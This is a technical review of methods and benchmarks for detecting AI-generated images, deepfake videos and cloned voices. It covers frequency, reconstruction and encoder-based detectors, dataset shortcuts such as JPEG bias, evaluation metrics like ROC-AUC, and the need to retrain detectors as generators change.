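Most generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it to full size, a step called upsampling. The new pixels depend on their neighbours in a regular way. The simplest method copies each value, so a row of 10, 40 and 25 becomes 10, 10, 40, 40, 25, 25, and every second pixel is identical to the one before it. Real generators use learned filters, which leave subtler patterns that also repeat across the image.

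NPR, a detector from 2024, directly examines the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Other detectors apply a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A pattern that repeats every few pixels shows up as a peak at one frequency. These peaks were strong in images from GANs. CNNSpot (2020) was trained on images from a single GAN but could also detect images from others.

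Detectors that rely on frequency traces have become less reliable. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, note that recent diffusion models leave fainter traces than GANs did, and that blurring an image can defeat many of these detectors. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, compared the average frequencies of images from several generators and found a distinctive pattern for each, so a detector that has learned one generator's pattern may miss images from another.

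### Reconstruction error

DIRE, introduced in 2023, measures how well a diffusion model can rebuild an image. The program converts the image into noise in a series of calculated steps, then has the model turn that noise back into a picture. For each pixel it computes

error = |original value − rebuilt value|

A diffusion model tends to reconstruct generated images more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests that an image is AI-generated. A separate network, trained on the reconstruction errors from both kinds of image, classifies each image as a photograph or AI-generated.

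Detecting generated images by rebuilding each one with a diffusion model is slow, and the result depends on which model is used. Zhang and colleagues report that such methods also lose much of their accuracy on images from GANs. AEROBLADE, a later method, requires no training and avoids the slow denoising steps by using only the autoencoder, the part of a diffusion system that compresses an image and expands it again.

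### Features from a pretrained encoder

A network trained from scratch on a few generators often learns their particular traces and treats everything else as real. UnivFD, also from 2023, tries to avoid this by using CLIP, the image-text network behind CLIPScore, without changing it. CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers f, and a small classifier computes

score = σ(w · f + b)

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. CLIP's own training used no "real" or "fake" labels, so its features are not tuned to any one generator's traces.

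CLIP's features mainly describe what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues found that these features clustered by subject rather than by whether the image was real. Encoders like CLIP also usually process a shrunken copy of the image, which loses fine texture. Later detectors are designed to recover some of the missing information. RINE uses CLIP's intermediate layers as well as its final output, while others use newer encoders, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, or adjust the encoder slightly during training.

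### Asking a vision-language model

A VLM can act as a detector without any special training. A tester shows it an image, asks whether the image is real, and can use the probability of each answer as a score. The model may detect an impossible shadow or a meaningless object that a texture-based detector would miss, but its encoder is similarly limited in capturing fine detail.

Yao and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. Their detector, LHSDet, examines small patches at full resolution, a reduced view of the whole image and an AI-written caption. A language model then classifies the image as real or AI-generated. Training adjusts only 0.23% of the system's parameters. LHSDet's lowest accuracy across ten unfamiliar generators was 85.3%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method.

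### How a detector learns a shortcut

GenImage, a widely used dataset from 2023, has about 1.33 million photos and 1.35 million images from eight generators, none newer than 2022. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on it learn from JPEG compression and image size. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) points out that several datasets share the underlying flaw of storing all the real images as JPEGs and the generated ones in lossless formats.

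JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail in each, leaving faint marks. If only the real images in a training dataset are JPEGs, a detector can learn to classify any image with these marks as real. This rule works on that dataset and on any test with the same flaw, but it fails when someone saves a generated image as a JPEG. When Grommelt and colleagues removed the differences in compression and size between real and generated images, detectors became much more robust to JPEG compression, and their results on unfamiliar generators changed significantly.

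Researchers now often compress the generated images to match the real ones, as *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) does with part of GenImage. This can expose a detector's reliance on a shortcut. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same with several older test sets in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, and NPR then scored exactly 0% on two groups of images, where guessing would have scored about 50%. To get every image wrong, NPR must have separated real from generated images perfectly and swapped the labels. It was most likely responding to compression.

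Detectors can also use subject matter as a shortcut. If most of the generated images in a dataset are fantasy portraits and most of the real ones are holiday photos, a detector can succeed by recognising fantasy portraits. One remedy is to describe each real photo in words and have a generator make an image from that description, so that both sets show similar things.

### REALIS

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, September 2026) combines these precautions in a dataset of 1.43 million images. The team started with 13 million web images and kept about 22% after removing duplicates, collages, watermarked pictures and other unsuitable material. A VLM described each remaining image, a language model shortened the description to a prompt of roughly 35 to 50 words, and three or four randomly chosen generators each made an image from that prompt. The team then held real and generated images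 to the same limits on properties such as brightness and complexity. The dataset covers 33 open and 9 commercial generators but leaves out older GANs, which followed the prompts poorly and which detectors caught almost every time.

The hardest part of the dataset, REALIS-Expert, has 130,000 images. To select them, the researchers described each image by its subject, objects and quality, and estimated how common real and generated images with similar descriptions were. They kept an image only if

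|log(p_real / p_generated)| ≤ 0.5

which means that neither kind was more than about 1.65 times as common as the other. They did not select images that current detectors get wrong, because that would have tied the test to the weaknesses of those detectors.

This matching lowered the average ROC-AUC of existing detectors only slightly, from 0.826 to 0.809 (0.5 is random guessing). Restricting the set to the strongest generators lowered it to 0.723, and keeping only high-quality images lowered it to 0.716. Most of the added difficulty therefore comes from the choice of generators.

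The researchers also made a processed copy of each test image by applying a random chain of one to five transformations. They used 35 transformations, including blur, noise, compression, cropping and colour changes, at five strengths. About a third of the images then received an invisible watermark, and three-quarters ended up smaller. The paper describes extreme settings as rare, but about 23% of the transformations in the released images are at the highest strength. Deliberate evasion is an even harder problem, because someone who wants to fool a detector can choose the changes it handles worst.

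The table shows ROC-AUC for four detectors, first as their developers released them ("off the shelf") and then after retraining on REALIS. The Expert figures cover its seven open generators.

| Detector | GenImage, off the shelf | Expert, off the shelf | Expert, retrained | Processed Expert, off the shelf | Processed Expert, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.851 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
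| SPAI | 0.854 | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.594 |
| UnivFD | 0.801 | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.422 | 0.752 |
| DRCT | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.826 | 0.535 | 0.685 |

RINE fell from 97.3% on GenImage to 44.3% on the processed Expert images. Given a random real image and a random generated one from that set, it rated the real one as more likely to be generated slightly more than half the time. No off-the-shelf conventional (non-VLM) detector scored above 55.0% on these images. Retraining raised the best score to 75.2%, which still means ranking about one in four such pairs in the wrong order.

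UnivFD achieved the best score on processed images, although other retrained detectors did better on unprocessed ones. DMID, one of the strongest of these, fell to about 0.63 after processing. UnivFD may hold up better because the broad features of its pretrained encoder survive compression and blur better than fine pixel patterns do.

Processing also changed the kind of errors detectors made. Repeated JPEG compression mostly caused conventional detectors to miss more generated images. Neural compression, in which a neural network shrinks and rebuilds a file, mostly caused false alarms on real photos, probably because the rebuilt photos contain pixels that a network produced.

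### How the vision-language models did

The researchers asked 18 open-weight VLMs to judge the Expert images without training them for the task. The models' median ROC-AUC was 0.625 on unprocessed images and 0.538 on processed ones. The largest Qwen3-VL model scored highest on the unprocessed images (0.734), and Gemma-4 31B scored highest on the processed ones (0.622). On the hardest images, a VLM with no training for the task beat every off-the-shelf conventional detector, but it was still much too weak to rely on.

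Processing made the VLMs more likely to call any image AI-generated, so they missed fewer fakes but wrongly flagged more real photos. Judged only by the share of fakes caught, they would seem to have improved.

Qwen3-VL scored lower with written reasoning, falling from 0.706 to 0.613 for the 8B version and from 0.688 to 0.636 for the 30B version. Extra reasoning also did little to improve results on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The test included no leading commercial VLMs, which might do better.

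### Which generators are hardest to detect

ROC-AUC on unprocessed Expert images, averaged over the retrained detectors, ranged from 0.64 for Kandinsky 5 to 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo. In a related comparison, the generator affected average scores far more than the subject of the picture did, with a variation of about 0.31 between generators and 0.05 between types of content.

It is hard to predict which generators' images will be difficult to detect. Detectors scored only slightly lower on commercial generators than on open ones, averaging 0.744 and 0.754. On the ordinary test set, they did almost as well on generators missing from their training data (0.853) as on those included in it (0.865). Better images were not always harder to detect. Among open generators, HiDream-I1-Full won the most comparisons scored by automatic models of human preference, yet its images were fairly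 easy to detect. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev but were harder to detect, so generators that share a component do not necessarily leave the same traces.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

The retrained DMID had a ROC-AUC of about 0.92 on images from SRPO, a version of FLUX.1-dev, but detected only 35% of them at its default threshold of 0.5. This is possible because ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold.

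DMID gave low scores to nearly all images and flagged fewer than 1% of real ones. A lower threshold would have caught more generated images but also raised more false alarms. LASTED had the same problem more severely, with a ROC-AUC of 0.81 on the Expert images but a recall of only 12%. EFFORT had the opposite problem and flagged more than half of all real images.

On average, the retrained detectors caught 69.3% of generated images in the ordinary test set and 44.7% in the Expert set, while wrongly flagging about 16% of real images in both. If 1 in 100 uploads were AI-generated, fewer than 3% of the images flagged at the Expert rates would be AI-generated. An operator can set a better threshold using labelled images, but those have to include images from recent generators and images processed in the same ways as the operator's files.

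### Methods that report above 90%

Two methods from 2026 have much better published results. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generator's usual output covers only a small part of what it can produce. Its method, PROBE, adjusts a generator to produce realistic images that are difficult for a particular detector, then trains the detector on them.

With DINOv2 as the encoder, PROBE raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and generated images) from 87.4% to 93.9% across seven benchmarks. Having more training images does not fully explain the improvement. In a test with a smaller network on five benchmarks, extra images generated in the ordinary way added 4.6 points, while PROBE's images added 13.1.

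Relative Patch Response, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, starts with a photo and a copy that a Stable Diffusion autoencoder has compressed and rebuilt. The two show the same scene, so subject matter cannot be a shortcut. The researchers mix patches from both into two new images, with more rebuilt patches in one than in the other, and the network scores every patch. Because the encoder lets patches influence one another, even a patch that is the same in both mixtures can change its score. The method subtracts this effect:

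relative response = average score change of patches that go from photo to copy − average score change of patches that stay photo

If the first group's scores rise by 0.9 and the second group's by 0.3, the relative response is 0.6. Training pushes this number to be positive and applies a matching rule to patches that go from copy to photo.

The method averaged 95.7% across eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for UnivFD and 89.2% for DDA, the best earlier method. Much of the lead over DDA comes from a newer encoder. With the same encoder, DINOv3, DDA averaged 93.2%, so the new training method accounts for about 2.5 points of the 6.5-point lead.

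Both papers also report average or minimum accuracies above 90% on processed images. PROBE stayed above 90% under the strongest blur, compression and shrinking that Cao and colleagues tried. Relative Patch Response averaged 92.1% over fourteen conditions, although it fell behind two rivals at JPEG qualities below 80 and when images were half their original size. These tests are much easier than the one in REALIS:

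| | PROBE's processing test | Processed REALIS-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | GenImage's eight, from 2022 or earlier | Seven, from 2024 and 2025 |
| Changes to each image | One | One to five, often followed by shrinking |
| JPEG quality | 95 to 65 | 45 to 7 |
| Measure | Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold | ROC-AUC |

The strongest compression in PROBE's test is milder than the weakest JPEG setting in REALIS. The test for Relative Patch Response also used GenImage and one type of change at a time. All three papers include results for the older detector DRCT, which give a rough idea of the difference in difficulty. DRCT averaged about 70% on the main benchmarks in each of the two new methods' papers, but was close to guessing on REALIS's processed Expert images. The new methods faced a stricter test in one respect, because they were scored on balanced accuracy, which, unlike ROC-AUC,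 penalises a bad threshold.

Both papers' results still deserve weight, because REALIS probably damages many images more than ordinary sharing does, and both methods did well on images collected from social networks. On WildRF, which contains images from Reddit, Facebook and X, PROBE scored 96.9% and Relative Patch Response 97.6%. These scores are good evidence that the methods can handle the processing that platforms apply, but weaker evidence that they can detect images from new generators, since these collections date from 2024. PROBE scored only 66.8% on images from FLUX, and Relative Patch Response scored 68.3% on photos that AI had only partly changed.

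### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

A public competition gives a better idea of what is possible on hard images. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) describes a contest run by largely the same team as REALIS. The contest used 42 generators and applied chains of one to five transformations, drawn from a set of 36. The training data came from 20 open generators, and the organisers kept most of the best open generators and all the commercial ones for the later stages. 511 people registered, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries.

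| Team (final rank) | ROC-AUC, unprocessed images | ROC-AUC, processed images |
|---|---|---|
| MICV (1st) | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| Ant International (2nd) | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard (3rd) | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| Shallow Real (9th) | 0.995 | 0.834 |

The winners' 0.972 is far above the 0.752 in REALIS, although the two datasets are similar in design. This is partly because REALIS-Expert is a deliberately difficult selection, but the winning teams also used much more data and larger models. MICV trained on millions of images, including some that it bought or obtained through the official services of commercial generators such as GPT-Image, Seedream and Nano Banana Pro. Ant International combined two copies of a 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model. Both teams trained heavily on distorted images. The retrained detectors in REALIS were mostly older designs, and their training included only the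 simpler kinds of distortion.

The figure of 0.752 is therefore not a limit on what detectors can achieve. But MICV had trained on close relatives of some of the commercial generators in the test, so the challenge was not purely a test of unfamiliar generators. The contest used ROC-AUC, which does not measure whether the winners' thresholds would work in practice. Shallow Real ranked third on unprocessed images but ninth on processed ones, which confirms that success on unprocessed images is a poor guide to robustness.

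Accuracy at this level takes a lot of computing power. Ant International's system processes about 2.2 images a second on a high-end A100 chip, or roughly 190,000 a day. A platform that checked 10 million uploads a day would need more than 50 such chips. Reagvis Labs' system needs less than 4 GB of graphics memory, but it scored 0.860 on processed images.

### Retraining as generators change

Even recent detectors need new training data. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested 15 published detectors on images they collected from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. The best detector had an accuracy of 55.4%, and most were close to 50%. Three caught no more than 0.2% of the generated images. Lowering their thresholds would not have made them accurate, because their scores also separated generated images from real ones poorly.

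Retraining on 12,660 of the new images raised the best existing detectors to 87.1%, and the researchers' own detector, MAFDNet, reached 88.5%. Much of this improvement disappeared on other data. MAFDNet scored 68.3% on one other collection and 69.8% on *DailyBench* (2026), which has images from seven recent generators, including GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. LTD, one of the two detectors that had reached 87.1%, fell to 51.9% on *DailyBench* because it classified 90% of the real images as fake. It had apparently learned another kind of shortcut, recognizing real images by how they look in one dataset.

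More varied training data can help detectors. Community Forensics, a 2025 dataset, has 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, many of them variants shared by hobbyists. In experiments with the dataset, detectors did better on unfamiliar generators as the number and diversity of training generators grew. But the real images used in training matter as much as the generated ones. *SSAFE* (2026) compares detectors trained on different datasets by testing them on recent photos and the output of 28 generators. A detector trained on 50,000 images from a dataset with 35 generation methods caught every image from GPT-Image-1 but also flagged 70% of real photos as generated. One trained on 10,000 carefully chosen images from eight methods caught 94% of the GPT-Image-1 images and flagged fewer than 2% of real photos.

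Retraining can also make a detector worse on images it used to classify well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining UnivFD on REALIS lowered its ROC-AUC on WildFake, an older dataset, from 0.81 to 0.55. The safest solution is to retrain on all the old and new images together, but this takes more computation with every new generator.

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, instead update an existing detector with a few images from each new generator. They estimate the harm to earlier abilities as

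forgetting ≈ ½ × (θ_new − θ_old)ᵀ H (θ_new − θ_old)

where θ stands for the network's settings and H describes how sharply its error on the old images rises as those settings move. For a single setting, this is half the curvature times the square of the change. The method therefore allows large changes only where they do little harm. It then blends the old and new networks. In the simplest version of the theory, after T rounds of training the blend is

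θ = ((T − 1)/T) × θ_old + (1/T) × θ_new

so the tenth update would keep 90% of the old settings and take 10% from the new ones. The method averaged 92.2% accuracy on 27 generators presented in order of release, but the newest dated from August 2024.

Collecting images for a detector update may take more resources than training. MICV trained its winning system in about eight hours on 32 A100 chips. An update also requires images from each new generator and suitable real photos to match. Many of these generators are available only through paid services, and Ding and colleagues reused existing images from five of their 26 generators to save money. Until a detector is updated, it has to classify the new generator's images using what it learned from older ones.

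## Detecting face-swapped video and cloned voices

Video and speech contain evidence that a still image lacks. A face should keep its shape from one frame to the next, and the mouth's movements should match the words. But a forger can leave most of a recording untouched and change only the few seconds that matter, so a detector may have very little fake material to find.

### Kinds of forgery

Most forged video and audio belongs to one of five types:

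- A face swap puts one person's face on another person in an existing video. The body, the background and much of the movement remain real.
- Reenactment keeps the person's own face but changes its expression or movement, usually to copy someone else's. Lip-syncing is a narrower form that alters only the mouth to fit new speech.
- A talking head starts from a single photo and a voice recording. Software generates all of the facial movement.
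- Fully generated video has no real footage underneath. A model produces the whole scene, often from a written prompt.
- Cloned speech imitates a particular voice. The software either reads out new text in that voice or converts a recording of another speaker.

### What detectors look for

A face swap blends a new face into an existing frame, which can leave a visible or measurable edge. The detector SBI learns to find such edges without training on any deepfakes. Instead, its developers trained it on real photos into which they had blended slightly altered copies of the same photos. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) lists four faults that SBI learns to recognise this way: a blending boundary, misplaced facial features, mismatched colours and inconsistent fine detail. Looking for a blended edge is of little use on fully generated video, which has no pasted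 face.

Forged faces can also flicker, because small errors in skin or outline change from frame to frame. FTCN, a detector from 2021, looks for these changes over time. LipForensics, from the same year, reuses a network trained to read lips and checks whether the mouth moves naturally. Other detectors check whether the mouth matches the soundtrack, since the lips should close for a "b" or a "p", for example. Dubbed video also fails this check, even if nobody has altered the picture. Detectors that combine sound and picture can also perform close to chance on new data. *DFD-Lab* (2026) tested three of them on an outside dataset, and their ROC-AUCs were between 0.458 and 0.538, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

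Software can also estimate a pulse from video, because skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. A face swap may keep part of the pulse from the video underneath, but a generated talking head has no underlying video. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *PulseGuard*, tested an older pulse detector, DeepFakesON-Phys, on talking heads from seven generators. Its published ROC-AUC on face swaps was 0.999, but it scored 0.576 on the talking heads. Their own detector scored 0.826, or 0.754 on average when they withheld a generator from its training data.

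That detector may not be responding to a missing heartbeat, and Harraq and Aldwairi do not claim it is. They took samples from throughout each real video but only from the start of each fake one. They also stretched short fakes to 160 frames, which would change the rhythm of any signal in them. The detector's score ranged from 0.617 to 0.937 depending on the generator.

Voice detectors analyse the sound wave or its spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Speech generators can leave unnaturally smooth or regular patterns in the sound. RawNet2 works on the raw wave, and AASIST looks for relationships between frequencies and moments in time.

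### From FaceForensics++ to Celeb-DF++

Researchers have trained and tested most of these video detectors on a small family of datasets:

| Benchmark | Year | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 2019 | Four forgery methods applied to the same 1,000 YouTube videos, at three levels of compression |
| Celeb-DF v2 | 2020 | 5,639 more convincing face swaps, based on 590 real videos of 59 celebrities |
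| DeepfakeBench | 2023 | One set of preparation steps and test rules for the existing datasets |
| DF40 | 2024 | 40 newer methods, including face swaps, reenactment and faces made by diffusion models |
| Celeb-DF++ | 2025 | 53,196 fakes from 22 methods, covering face swaps, reenactment and talking heads |

FaceForensics++ is still the usual training set, so testing on another dataset measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar data. On Celeb-DF++, detectors still found face swaps fairly reliably but did much worse on reenactment and talking heads. Effort, the best detector in the benchmark's own evaluation, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.83.

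Some of these datasets aren't fully independent. Celeb-DF++ uses the same celebrities' real videos as Celeb-DF v2, so a detector trained on one has an advantage when tested on the other. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore withholds whole families of datasets from training, since withholding a single dataset could leave a related one in the training data.

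The cues described above all weaken on harder material. The table combines results from Pirogov and Artemev, Harraq and Aldwairi, and two papers discussed below: *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) and *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

| Cue | Detector | ROC-AUC on Celeb-DF v2 | ROC-AUC on a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
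| Blending edges | SBI | 0.932 | 0.759 (swaps from the Inswapper program) |
| Flicker | FTCN | 0.869 | 0.50 (videos that circulated in 2024) |
| Mouth movement | LipForensics | 0.824 | 0.735 (DFDC, a large set of acted videos) |
| Pulse | DeepFakesON-Phys | 0.999 | 0.576 (talking heads) |

### Fakes that people actually shared

Researchers create the fakes in laboratory datasets. Chandra and colleagues instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from social media and users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspected fakes, and covers 88 websites and 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of manipulation. They removed images and videos without realistic faces.

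The researchers then tested three open detectors for each medium, fine-tuned them on 60% of the material and tested them again on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models. The table gives ROC-AUCs.

| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open detectors on their original tests (average) | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| The same detectors on the 2024 material (average) | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
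| Best open detector after fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Best commercial model | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The paper describes the first change as a fall of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although its table implies 41% for video. The open detectors had lost almost all of their ability to tell real from fake. The percentages understate this loss because a detector that guesses at random still scores 0.5.

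People usually submit a file because they can't judge it themselves, so submitted files are probably harder to classify than a random sample of what circulates. They also include forgeries that most detectors were not designed for. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was 31% lower on videos where only some of the faces were fake, and 17.4% lower on videos with changes outside the face. After fine-tuning, the first gap shrank to about 17%, but the second grew to 35%. A detector that crops each frame to a face cannot detect an altered object in the background.

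Chandra and colleagues argue that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. But the labellers could search for the original video, so their agreement is weak evidence of how accurate a program could be with the file alone.

### Open and commercial detectors

Commercial models clearly outperform open detectors used as released, but fine-tuning the open detectors closes much of the gap. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, returned to UnivFD, the simple image detector based on a pretrained encoder. In Chandra and colleagues' test, UnivFD had labelled every image fake after fine-tuning. With better training settings, the same approach reached 81% accuracy on the images, compared with 82% for the best commercial model. The commercial advantage therefore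 seems to come largely from suitable data and careful training.

Another reason the audio comparison favours commercial models is that some of its labels depend on the kind of product being tested. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of tools on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects political material shared on social media since 2018. Ten paid annotators labelled each item from its appearance and context, and specialists then reviewed the labels. Items labelled "fake" included memes and simple Photoshop edits, which many AI detectors do not target.

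| Detector | Images: ROC-AUC | Images: fakes missed | Videos: ROC-AUC | Videos: fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3Net (academic) | 0.715 | 2.9% | 0.574 | 5.3% |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 0.958 | 5.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 0.945 | 18.5% | 0.780 | 66.0% |
| Incode (commercial) | 0.527 | 2.6% | 0.447 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 (vision-language model) | 0.966 | 18.0% | 0.853 | 36.9% |

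About 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that labelled everything fake would have high accuracy. F3Net had the highest image accuracy of the academic detectors, at 89.4%, but the published rates imply that it labelled all of the roughly 15 genuine images it processed as fake. Incode had an accuracy of 91.1% on the images it accepted, although its ROC-AUC was close to that of random guessing.

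Hive had the opposite problem on video, missing 93 of 141 fakes but flagging only about 3 of 32 genuine videos. These figures contradict the paper's discussion, which describes Hive as prone to flagging real videos. Its ROC-AUC of 0.78 suggests that a lower threshold would have helped. With only 32 genuine videos, however, one mistake changes the false positive rate by about 3 percentage points.

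GPT-5 did best overall, but some of these fakes were already famous. Lin and colleagues note that commercial vision-language models may look up information online, and their training data may also have included fact-checks of the fakes. Recognising a debunked image is useful, but it wouldn't help a model detect a new fake.

Detectors also raise false alarms on genuine political footage in newer tests. *CivicBench* (2026) pairs fully generated political videos with real clips of public events. Published detectors and detectors built to resist attacks, run at their developers' thresholds, flagged between 10.6% and 37.0% of the real clips as fake.

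Pirogov and Artemev's test is less realistic than its title suggests. They made more than 500,000 fakes themselves, using two popular face-swapping programs, and ran six open detectors on them. SBI did best, with a ROC-AUC of 0.955 on one program's output. When they shrank the fakes to 128 pixels, its score fell to 0.386, which means SBI usually rated real faces as more suspicious than fake ones.

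But they did not shrink the real images, so the result mixes the damage shrinking does to forgery traces with SBI's response to image size. The same flaw could help other detectors, and one reached a perfect score on one dataset after the researchers compressed only the fakes. Both researchers work at Sumsub, which sells identity checks, so they have a commercial interest in the weaknesses of free tools.

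### Can a simple probe match a specialist?

A detector may not need any specialised knowledge of forgery to score well on a benchmark. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one UnivFD adds to CLIP. Only the probe learned from real and fake examples, while the general-purpose encoders for video, images and speech stayed unchanged.

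| Test | Best probe | Best specialist in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench (fully generated video), ROC-AUC | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++ (forged faces), ROC-AUC | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| ASVspoof 2019 (forged speech), equal error rate | 4.78% | 4.04% |

On AIGVDBench, the probe beat eight of the ten specialist detectors, although it was trained on fakes from only one of the 31 generators. Pagon and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks largely reward a general understanding of video, images or speech. They also found that the probe did better on new generators whose output had features closer to those of the fakes in its training data than to those of real content. Adding generators to a benchmark may therefore not make it much more varied.

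The probes had an important advantage because Pagon and colleagues tried the features from every layer of each encoder and appear to have chosen the best layer from the test results. On Celeb-DF++, the probe scored 0.797 with layer 6 and 0.483 with layer 11. Someone without labelled examples of the new fakes would not know which layer to use.

The audit's results undermine the assumption that a complex detector with a high score must have learned something that a simple one has not. They don't show that the features are irrelevant to forgery. A general encoder may represent odd textures or unnatural movement because these help it describe any video.

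### A small adjustment that generalises

GenD, the detector that Yermakov and colleagues developed, gives a more favourable picture of specialised training. It changes only about 0.03% of a pretrained encoder's settings. Most of these belong to a repeated step called layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through the network:

y = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is a number entering the step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers alongside it. GenD adjusts only γ, β and a small classifier at the end, which helps preserve what the encoder has already learned. When retrained in full, the encoder quickly memorised the training set and did badly on other data.

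Yermakov and colleagues trained GenD on FaceForensics++ and tested it on 14 other datasets from 2019 to 2025. With three encoders, its average ROC-AUC was between 0.912 and 0.916, compared with 0.885 for Effort. A linear classifier on the unchanged encoders averaged only 0.707 to 0.760, which shows that a little specialised training can improve detection a great deal. This does not directly contradict the audit, because Yermakov and colleagues always used the encoder's final output rather than searching for the best layer. On Celeb-DF++, one version of GenD reached 0.895, well above both the probe and the best specialist in the audit, although differences in training and scoring make the comparison rough.

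GenD scores 32 frames separately and averages the results, so it does not use movement or sound. Adding a simple component to compare frames did not noticeably improve it. On these datasets, traces within single frames seem to be more useful than flicker or mismatched lips.

Yermakov and colleagues trained detectors on 20 sets that included the real video each fake was made from, and on 20 sets that did not. Detectors trained on the paired sets did better on other datasets, probably because they could not rely on the person or background to tell real from fake.

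The researchers chose GenD's settings using other videos from four of the 14 datasets, so those four were not completely unfamiliar. The 14 also exclude *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, on which earlier detectors with good laboratory scores failed. Still, later work has built on GenD's improvement. *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested three versions of a new method on 17 datasets, and all three beat GenD's best average of 0.916.

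### When scores shift between sources

Averages like GenD's treat each dataset separately. A platform receives files from many sources at once and has to apply one threshold to all of them. Suppose that a detector gives these invented scores:

| | Genuine videos | Fake videos |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Source B | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |

Within each source, every fake scores higher than every genuine video, so both ROC-AUCs are 1.0. Pooling the videos lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.75, because the fake scores higher in only 12 of the 16 pairs of one fake and one genuine video. A threshold of 0.5 would miss both fakes from source A and flag both genuine videos from source B.

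*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called Cross-AUC to expose this problem. It combines the average ROC-AUC across datasets with the Wasserstein distance between the scores of real and fake items. For two groups of equal size, this distance is the average gap between scores when both groups are sorted and paired in order, starting with the lowest from each. In the example, all four gaps are 0.2, so the distance is 0.2. If the genuine videos from both sources had scored 0.1 and 0.2 and the fakes 0.8 and 0.9, the distance would be 0.7.

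Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, use the name Cross-AUC for a different measure. They compare the real items R from one dataset with the fake items F from another, and average over all such pairs of K datasets:

Cross-AUC = (1 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ AUC(R_i, F_j), for i ≠ j

In the example, testing genuine videos from A against fakes from B gives a score of 1.0, but testing genuine videos from B against fakes from A gives 0. The average is 0.5, the same as guessing. Among real detectors, Forensics Adapter had the highest average within datasets (0.905) but scored only 0.665 on its worst cross-dataset pair. Luo and colleagues' own detector averaged slightly less within datasets (0.886) but scored 0.747 on its worst cross-dataset pair.

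Luo and colleagues' version is easier to interpret because it depends only on how items rank. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the scale of the scores, so stretching them towards 0 and 1 could increase it without correcting any ranking errors. Neither measure replaces testing the detector at the threshold an operator will use. In *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026), a detector kept part of its ROC-AUC on new data, but its accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 dropped sharply.

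### A universal detector or many known sources?

Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World*, argue that researchers should train detectors on as many known sources as possible, rather than expect a detector trained on one old dataset to recognise every future forgery. They would then require the detector to give a definite answer about each image without being told where the image came from. They argue that training a face detector takes little enough compute to repeat on all the data, which avoids the forgetting that can occur when developers add one source at a time.

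More data does not remove the threshold problem. Cheng and colleagues found that differences between sources can outweigh the difference between real and fake, as in the example above. To address this, they use a network that slightly alters each image before detection to make any forgery traces stand out.

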